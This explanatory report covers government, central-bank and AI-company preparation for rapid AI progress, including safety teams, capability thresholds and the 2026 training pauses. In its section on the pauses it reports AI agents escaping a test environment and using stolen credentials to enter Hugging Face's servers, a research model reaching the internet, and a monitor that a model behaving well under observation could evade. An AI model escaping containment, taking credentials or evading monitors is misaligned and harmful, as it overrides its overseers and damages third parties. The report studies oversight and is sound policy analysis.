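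## Which governments and central banks plan for rapid AI progress, and with what powers?

The Pentagon, the White House and the Bank of England each have staff whose work includes preparing for AI far more capable than today's. None has published a trigger as clear as the asteroid network's 1% rule. Planners usually use "rapid AI progress" to mean that AI matches skilled people across most intellectual work within a few years, or that it speeds up AI research itself. Either would be a discontinuous scenario, though it may no longer be unlikely.

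### How likely is it?

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. He means an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. A month earlier The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expected AGI within two to three years, using a stricter definition that covers the full range of human cognitive abilities. The company benefits when customers and investors believe AI is improving fast, but Legg had settled on 2028 as his central date by 2011, long before DeepMind had anything to sell.

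AI researchers as a group were more cautious, at least in 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Models have improved greatly since then, so a new survey would probably give earlier dates. Even the old figures are too high for a tail risk, since a 10% chance over four years is about 2.6% a year, five times the 1-in-200 yearly chance of the loss that European insurers must be able to withstand.

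In a survey reported by DiMolfetta (2026), dozens of current and former US officials saw at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents had worked in the Defense Department. This count doesn't show how common the view is in government, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to respond.

AGI could arrive without causing a crisis, so the two need separate probabilities. Suppose a finance ministry accepts a 50% chance of AGI within two years and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of mass job losses soon afterwards. The chance of both is 10%, compared with about 1% for a 1-in-200-year event over two years. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that would save £5bn if the event happened is worth up to £500m at 10% and £50m at 1%.

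At 10%, the scenario belongs beside the central forecast rather than in an occasional exercise, so each department has to work out which of its spending plans would fail. Planners also have less time, because a year-long study uses up half of a two-year warning. But sponsors have more reason to care, because if Legg is right, many of today's ministers will still be in office when AGI arrives.

The bodies that plan for this case differ widely in what they can do about it.

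| Body | What it prepares for | Staff and money | Power to make others act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | Military effects of future AI, including AGI | None named in the law | None of its own, but its members are senior Pentagon officials |
| AGI Preparedness Initiative (proposed) | AGI crises and the response to them | Hiring powers, but no sum named | None outside the Pentagon |
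| White House's Super Intelligence Force | Government dealings with AI companies | No budget | None by law |
| Bank of England | AI shocks to the financial system | Existing staff | Can raise banks' capital requirements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities in new models | Public funding, full-time staff | Tests models by agreement |
| Government Office for Science, OECD, RAND | Several possible AI futures | Existing staff | None |

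### A committee of very busy people

Nine months after Pete Hegseth closed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, Congress ordered his department to set up a committee on the future of AI. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed such a committee in July 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). The annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave it a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

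Under section 1535, the committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or reach AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, assess what adversaries are doing, and produce a strategy that covers staff, funding and humans' ability to override AI. Few laws require anyone to plan for a discontinuous scenario in this way.

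The law names thirteen officials as members of the committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, co-chair it. The others include the second-in-command of each armed service and the Pentagon's heads of research, purchasing, intelligence and budgets. All thirteen have other full-time jobs. The committee has six duties and must meet at least once every three months. If it held four two-hour meetings before its report was due, it would have an average of eighty minutes for each duty.

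The members would have to act on the report they write, which avoids the British horizon scanners' problem of reports that nobody reads. But they are also responsible for the plans that the report should question. A general who has spent years defending an expensive new tank has little reason to write that AI will soon make it obsolete. The secretary may add people from defence innovation centres, but the law does not reserve a seat for a critic.

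Another weakness is that section 1535 defines "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence (AGI). DefenseScoop's article *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition of AGI as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across any task". By that definition AGI could be far off, while by Legg's it may be a year away. A committee reluctant to change its plans can choose the stricter definition and conclude that it has plenty of time.

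### Has it met?

The law required Hegseth to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that he had done so or that the committee had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so the lack of an announcement proves little. In early December it was still unclear whether the committee had met. If it first met in October, a second meeting in January would satisfy the quarterly rule and be the last before the report.

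That report is due on 31 January 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. Outsiders can then judge the work, which they could rarely do with the Office of Net Assessment. But that office had about a dozen staff, while section 1535 specifies no staff or budget for the committee. Basumallik and colleagues think members may pass the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later. They note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, so such a committee can succeed if its chairs push it.

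They think that pressure from even one or two members of Congress could improve the odds. In March Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), is more specific than the law. He asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that it would speed up its own progress, whether that could give one country a lasting lead, and how the Pentagon would notice if China were close to such a lead. He also asked which signs, such as power use, cooling or the movement of chips, would reveal a secret AI project. Good answers would supply the measurable indicator that a trigger needs. It is unclear whether he got his briefing.

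The committee expires on 31 December 2027, the last day of the period in which Legg thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive. It has no set task for the eleven months between its report and that date. Congress presumably chose an end date to stop a temporary committee from becoming permanent, which is usually sensible. In this case, though, this means assuming that the Pentagon can finish its preparations in two years and then return to normal work.

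Section 1533, a companion provision, also sets an ordinary pace. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones, while companies release new models many times a year. The provision covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year. This threshold could exclude the most powerful AI systems, which may have very few users, at least at first, though it is a reasonable way to limit paperwork for ordinary software, where a program with few users can do little harm.

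Hegseth himself assumed the opposite in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not reliably do what its users intend). He might be right if China is close behind. But he settled the question without waiting for the committee that Congress had asked to study it only three weeks earlier.

### A proposal for a full-time team

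In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan (2026) proposed a stronger arrangement for the next year's defence act in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. His AGI Preparedness Initiative would be under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. It would have to run war games about AGI crises, then write plans for responding to them, including how the department would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. It would also list the legal powers and staff the department would still need to carry out those plans.

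Harrigan defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields, including weapons science, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. He also recommends that the department define tiers of AGI based on the abilities that matter most for national security. Tiers are more useful than a single threshold because planners can attach a different action to each.

The proposal addresses several of the committee's weaknesses. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate degree in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and an exchange programme would send staff to AI companies for at least ninety days at a time. The chief digital and AI officer would have to set measurable benchmarks within 180 days and explain any that the department missed. The findings would also have to inform the military's contingency plans within a year. None of the five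 closed teams compared earlier had a user who was required to use its findings in this way.

But the amendment would make the same official responsible for getting AI into use and for preparing for its dangers. John Foster's plan for the Navy's submarine programme avoided this kind of double duty. The initiative would also assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure central project, and a department asked whether it should run a huge new programme may be inclined to say yes. The amendment sets no end date or budget.

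By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and it is unclear whether the House adopted Harrigan's amendment.

### The White House's task force

President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, that autumn. Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the intelligence director; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that it has no statutory authority, budget or place in government, and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Like the Pentagon's committee,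 where Michael also has a seat because of his post, it relies on people who have other jobs to do.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle fast-moving AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon's report is due. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks to computer security and infrastructure, its possible use in biological weapons, and the control of AI models. Two groups will therefore be writing about much the same dangers at the same time, which could serve as a check if each reads the other's draft, but nothing requires them to.

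Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the force is meant to work with. This gives him legal powers that the force lacks, but it may make the companies more guarded with the force. The administration prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them, as Vice President JD Vance stressed in remarks covered in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Clayton may let the companies set up their own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

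A June executive order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). Early access could let planners see a jump in ability before the public does. But a committee that meets every three months could miss the whole 30 days, so somebody would need authority to act between meetings.

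The administration has also made planning harder by changing the vocabulary. In an order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), it told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use the term for AI far beyond human ability. If officials also use it for customer-service chatbots, they will need another name for the systems that the Pentagon's committee is supposed to consider.

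### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

The Bank of England can make banks hold capital against possible losses, a power none of the American groups has. In early 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance, and asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

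Breeden rejected the charge and described three kinds of scenario work. Bank staff are estimating how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and the main financial markets, so that the Bank's stress tests cover the range of outcomes. They are adding AI to tests of how firms cope with cyber attacks and failed systems. They and their foreign counterparts are also simulating AI agents that trade in financial markets to find out when the agents would all sell at once and make a crisis worse.

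The trading simulations rely least on past experience. An agent told only to protect its own fund will sell when prices fall, even if its sales push prices down further. The Bank wants to explore how an agent's goals could take account of the public interest. If that worked, supervisors could one day set rules for trading software's goals, as well as for the firms that use it.

The Treasury Committee still had a point. Breeden promised that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified" but gave no threshold for acting. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in April that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though it thought the risk could grow quickly. One of the Bank's main measures of adoption is a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority every two years, most recently for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*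 (2026). If some use of AI doubled every six months, it would grow sixteenfold between two surveys. Breeden also cited regular meetings with firms, which could catch such growth sooner.

The Treasury Committee also wanted ministers to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee them directly. When Breeden wrote, the Treasury had not designated any.

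### What the Bank has done since

By July the Bank was warning about overexcited markets, corporate debt and cyber threats linked to AI, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026). It committed to testing firms in its November *Financial Stability Report*. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test of operational resilience will include threats from the most advanced AI, and that the authorities will rehearse their response to several cyber attacks at once. The committee also examined how AI agents at different firms might react to the same news in the same way (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

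The operational test is unlikely to change a capital requirement. Such tests measure how quickly a firm could restore payments and other services, and the Bank's earlier cyber tests did not set capital. The Financial Policy Committee can change requirements more directly through the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that it can raise or lower on its own judgement. For the invented bank with £100bn of risk-weighted assets, all in Britain, raising the buffer by half a percentage point would mean holding another £500m. The committee kept the buffer at 2% while flagging risks from AI, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

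The Bank could also include an AI shock in its main stress test of banks, which would probably have the greatest effect. Its recent scenarios have had other causes. In one published in June 2026, a breakdown in trade sends inflation soaring and output plunging (Lyon, 2026, *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*).

Much of the Bank's published concern is about the AI boom ending badly. The Bank estimates that large technology firms will issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). Those bonds would lose value if AI disappoints. Rapid AI progress would hurt different borrowers. Breeden noted that fears of AI disruption had already helped drive down software companies' shares, and that private lenders are heavily exposed to those companies. A commercial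 bank that prepared only for a crash could still be lending heavily to companies that better AI would ruin.

Rapid AI success could also make the models that estimate losses in a scenario unreliable. Suppose a bank estimates from past recessions that credit card losses rise by half a point for each point that unemployment rises, and by another half a point for each point that output falls. In a recession with unemployment up four points and output down four, the model predicts four extra points of losses. In an AI boom, unemployment might rise by four points while output grew by four. The model would then predict no extra losses, even though people who had lost their jobs would still miss payments. Past data would not reveal the mistake, because output has usually fallen when unemployment rose sharply.

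Supervisors have good reasons to rely on history. Banks already contest loss estimates based on real recessions, and they would contest invented ones more fiercely. Breeden also stressed that rules should be proportionate, so that they don't discourage firms from using AI that would benefit customers. An exploratory scenario would let the Bank try out unfamiliar assumptions before it has to defend them as a basis for capital requirements.

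### Institutes that imagine several AI futures

The Bank gets help from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The institute works by agreement with AI companies, which gives it better access to new models than most planners have, but it cannot compel a company to cooperate. In late 2025 it reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that pace the length would grow eightfold in two years, or 64-fold if AI research sped up and the doubling time fell to four months. The measured trend is the best available starting point, but extending it assumes that the pace of AI research stays the same.

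In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from one in which AI disappoints to one in which advanced AI behaves unpredictably. It did not give them probabilities. Scenario writers often avoid probabilities because readers tend to pick the most likely future and ignore the rest. But without them, a department can just as easily pick the future it finds most comfortable.

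Early in 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, described four paths to 2030 that it considered plausible, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In 2024, however, its economists had estimated that AI would add only 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. They multiplied the share of work that AI could affect by the share of firms likely to adopt it and the gain for each adopter.

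In round numbers, if AI affects half of all work, 40% of firms adopt it and each gains 30%, productivity rises by 6% over ten years, or about 0.6% a year. If 80% adopted it and each gained 60%, the rise would be 24%, or about 2.2% a year. There is a serious argument for basing adoption on earlier technologies, as the economists did, because electricity and computers took decades to change productivity while firms reorganised their work around them. But a finance ministry that bases its budget on the lower figure has already ruled out the OECD's fastest path.

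In 2025 RAND, the American research institute, described an exercise for people who might have to respond to an AI crisis. They played the president's most senior security advisers during a wave of cyber attacks that turned out to be the work of AI systems. The players struggled to decide what to do without knowing whether a state, a terrorist group or an AI was responsible. By dropping the usual assumption that a person is behind every attack, the exercise showed them why that assumption mattered. But nobody was obliged to close the gap it revealed in the government's powers, as was also the case after Crimson Contagion, the American pandemic exercise of 2019.

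## Can AI companies keep teams that plan against their own business?

The companies that build the most advanced AI also employ people to work out how it could cause a disaster. These teams face a sharper conflict of interest than most of those described so far, because their employer makes money from the progress that worries them. The Navy's missile office welcomed news of a weakness in its submarines, which brought money for a repair. At an AI company, a dangerous capability can also be a selling point. A model that finds security holes on its own could help criminals break into banks, but banks would also pay to use it.

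Delay is expensive too. If a new model would bring in $100m a week and the safety team asks for three more weeks of tests, the delay would cost the company $300m, far more than the team's salaries. Most of the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, would go to people outside the company. Leaders who fear a catastrophe and want the team may still resent the delay.

### OpenAI's short-lived teams

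OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has repeatedly set up such teams and dissolved them. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team and gave it four years to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. But the company kept buying more, so the team's share of the total would shrink. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that share would fall to 1.25% after four years.

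The team lasted ten months. TNW reports that OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left. Leike wrote on X that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that it never came close to getting the fifth it was promised. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and so did John Schulman, who had taken over his work.

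In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, was leaving and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He wanted to publish more freely and to avoid the bias, or the appearance of bias, that comes with working for the company he was writing about, though he did not say OpenAI had silenced him.

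A smaller mission alignment team, whose job was to promote the company's stated mission, lasted until February 2026. According to Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, OpenAI moved the team's members to other divisions. The company called this a routine reorganisation.

The remaining team, Preparedness, tests models for abilities that could cause mass harm. OpenAI created it in 2023 and moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning the next year. By spring 2025 the company had spread the work across several teams. That December it advertised for a new head of preparedness to design the tests and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It filled the post in early 2026.

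In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems left, and the company put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a serious argument, because red teams that keep their distance from engineers often learn too late what the engineers are building, but the change also makes Glaese responsible for both the research and the checks on it.

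A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding it and told TNW that the leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, so they disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The White House's merger of its pandemic directorate caused a similar argument.

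Staff departures may matter more than the label. By mid-August the head of ethics, the former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, and most of these people made no public complaint. But their successors have to rebuild the trust and the knowledge of past arguments that let a safety officer say no.

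That October, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote to the company's oversight groups that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. The company accused them of a breach of trust over sensitive information and denied that safety concerns were the reason. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both versions. Outsiders cannot judge between them without the messages, but whoever is right, a researcher who isn't sure what counts as a breach will probably share less with outside investigators.

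### Who can stop a launch

The three companies with the best-known testing programmes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, divide the work in similar ways.

| Company | Who tests for dangerous abilities | Who decides on a launch | Check from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness staff, under the head of safety | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A committee of the board |
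| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team and alignment researchers | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under its 2025 policy | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers inside the company | An internal governance body, after a written safety review | Google's own councils |

The people who run the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cannot stop a launch themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards and leaders "can approve or reject" the recommendations. In 2024, Anthropic gave the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Shane Legg, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, expects AGI within a few years, so at least one reviewer there is unlikely to assume business as usual.

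Two arrangements bring in people who are less dependent on the company. Anthropic set up a trust, whose members own none of its shares, to choose a majority of its directors. At OpenAI, the board's safety committee can halt a release, and Delaware's attorney general made that power one of her conditions for not opposing the company's restructuring in October 2025. A chief executive who tried to weaken the committee would therefore risk a dispute with a state official, a protection the Superalignment team never had. But as far as is publicly known, the committee has never stopped a launch by overruling the company's leaders.

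### Thresholds reached and thresholds rewritten

A capability threshold is a written rule that a company must apply stronger safeguards once its tests show a model has a particular dangerous ability. Staff choose an ability, such as hacking, describe a dangerous level of it, build tests for it and list the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI uses two levels. It will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at "Critical" it must have safeguards in place even during development.

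The written levels describe what a model could do in the world, but tests cover only a sample of tasks. If a model breaks into 12 of 40 practice networks in March and 26 in June, staff still have to judge whether 26 amounts to the ability described in the rule. Companies have often acted when they could not rule out that a model had reached a level. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons.

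OpenAI did the same with Astra, a then unreleased model, in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability, and on 1 September it confirmed it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have lost 25 days. The threshold delayed and changed the product, but OpenAI has since released it with stronger safeguards.

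Companies have also loosened their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, choosing to address it through its product usage rules instead.

Anthropic retreated further. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued.

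The argument against one company stopping alone has some merit. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave illustrative numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with someone else, Anthropic stopping alone doubles the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%. But every company can believe that it is the safer leader. If three companies each believe this, none will stop, even if all three think that everyone should.

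Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI started to revise its Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds, most of which date from 2023. Changing a rule just as it takes effect is reason for suspicion, as with the WHO's pandemic phases in 2009. But the changes OpenAI announced with the revision made its safeguards stricter. It is too early to tell whether the new text will keep the duty to stop.

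### Three halts in four months

The 2026 pauses are the best evidence that AI companies will give up something valuable for safety. They differ in what set them off.

| Halt | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A break-in by its models, and the Astra threshold | Part of its training | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
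| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to its chief executive | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

The first began with an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for information that would help them finish a task. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each job before letting it resume.

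OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by practising tasks for rewards, on models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and that it had never before paused development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and the Astra finding as joint causes, so one cannot tell from the pause what the threshold would have achieved alone. The company kept running smaller training jobs and allowed some work on Astra that met its new rules.

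Those rules come close to providing a usable trigger. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, staff in safety, security and research then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and otherwise they should pause the work. Nobody has to prove danger before the pause, which removes the delay that defeated Israel's devil's advocate. But the alert and review can take an hour in total, and software can attack a server in minutes.

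OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Superalignment team was promised the same share but had to ask for it. The monitoring's share is harder to take away because it is built into each job and grows as the company does more.

The August rules did not prevent another escape. In September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) identifies the weak point as DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October without internet access. It had announced tighter network isolation only a month before the escape, so it was still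 learning from accidents, but it stopped much faster than it had after the Hugging Face incident.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stronger kind of rule, under which developers would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. The people who want to train the model would have to show that it is safe, which would reverse the usual burden of proof. The rule would also require the company to use its safety staff's work. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and whoever judges the documents would still work for the company.

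OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the more complete system the company had by November, which covers research, use by staff and release to the public. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research job now stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and its output ends within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster than an hour, at least for escapes the monitors can detect, but a model that behaves well under observation would not trigger the automatic stop.

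### A delay without an accident

Anthropic resisted the idea of a pause that summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had forced OpenAI to stop. But by then it had found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a general slowdown in AI development.

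On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

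If Amodei's account is right, this is the only one of the three halts that came from a plan. No published trigger required it, since Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier. The company's leaders chose to halt, and they could choose differently next time. There is no public sign that a safety team demanded the delay over their objections, so the episode tells us more about what the leaders want than about what the team can do.

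In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may still do little to slow the race, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies are not waiting. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the company's schedule.

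The length of the delay may be the wrong measure, though. If 100 people spend only those six weeks on safety, they will do about 600 person-weeks of work, or roughly twelve years for one person. The delay is worthwhile if this work produces better security or a reliable test that would not otherwise exist by January, even if the delay does not slow rival companies. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing what the staff finished.

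### What state laws can hold in place

All of these arrangements began as company policy, and companies have changed them when they wished. State laws are starting to make some of them harder to drop.

| State | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
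| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Report critical incidents within 72 hours, pay for independent audits every year from 2028 |

These laws already affect what companies plan for. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian rules and a European code of practice. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a year before.

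However, OpenAI now has both a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, and a voluntary Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical threshold behind the August pause. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds. OpenAI can probably rewrite the Critical threshold without breaking any state law, provided it follows the document it wrote for regulators. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, point out that new laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account. Such laws may also lead companies to promise less.

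The fines are small. New York can fine a company up to $1m for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. A company with revenue of $1bn a week takes in that much every ten minutes. It is likely to worry more about publicity and lawsuits.

Reporting rules may also leave out near misses, the warnings planners most need. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident mainly if it kills or injures someone, so a research model that reaches the internet and harms nobody may not qualify. The state's whistleblower protection covers safety staff who go to the authorities or raise concerns inside the company, but it may not cover those who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR.

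None of the three laws requires a company to keep a particular team, though Illinois's audits may come closest. CPO Magazine describes them as yearly third-party checks of a developer's safeguards. An auditor will need test results, records of decisions and someone who can explain them, which a company that has scattered its testers might struggle to provide. The audits could therefore give companies a reason to keep safety staff, as bank supervision gives banks a reason to keep stress testers. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. The first audits are also not due until 2028, which leaves companies at least another year to reorganise these teams as they like.
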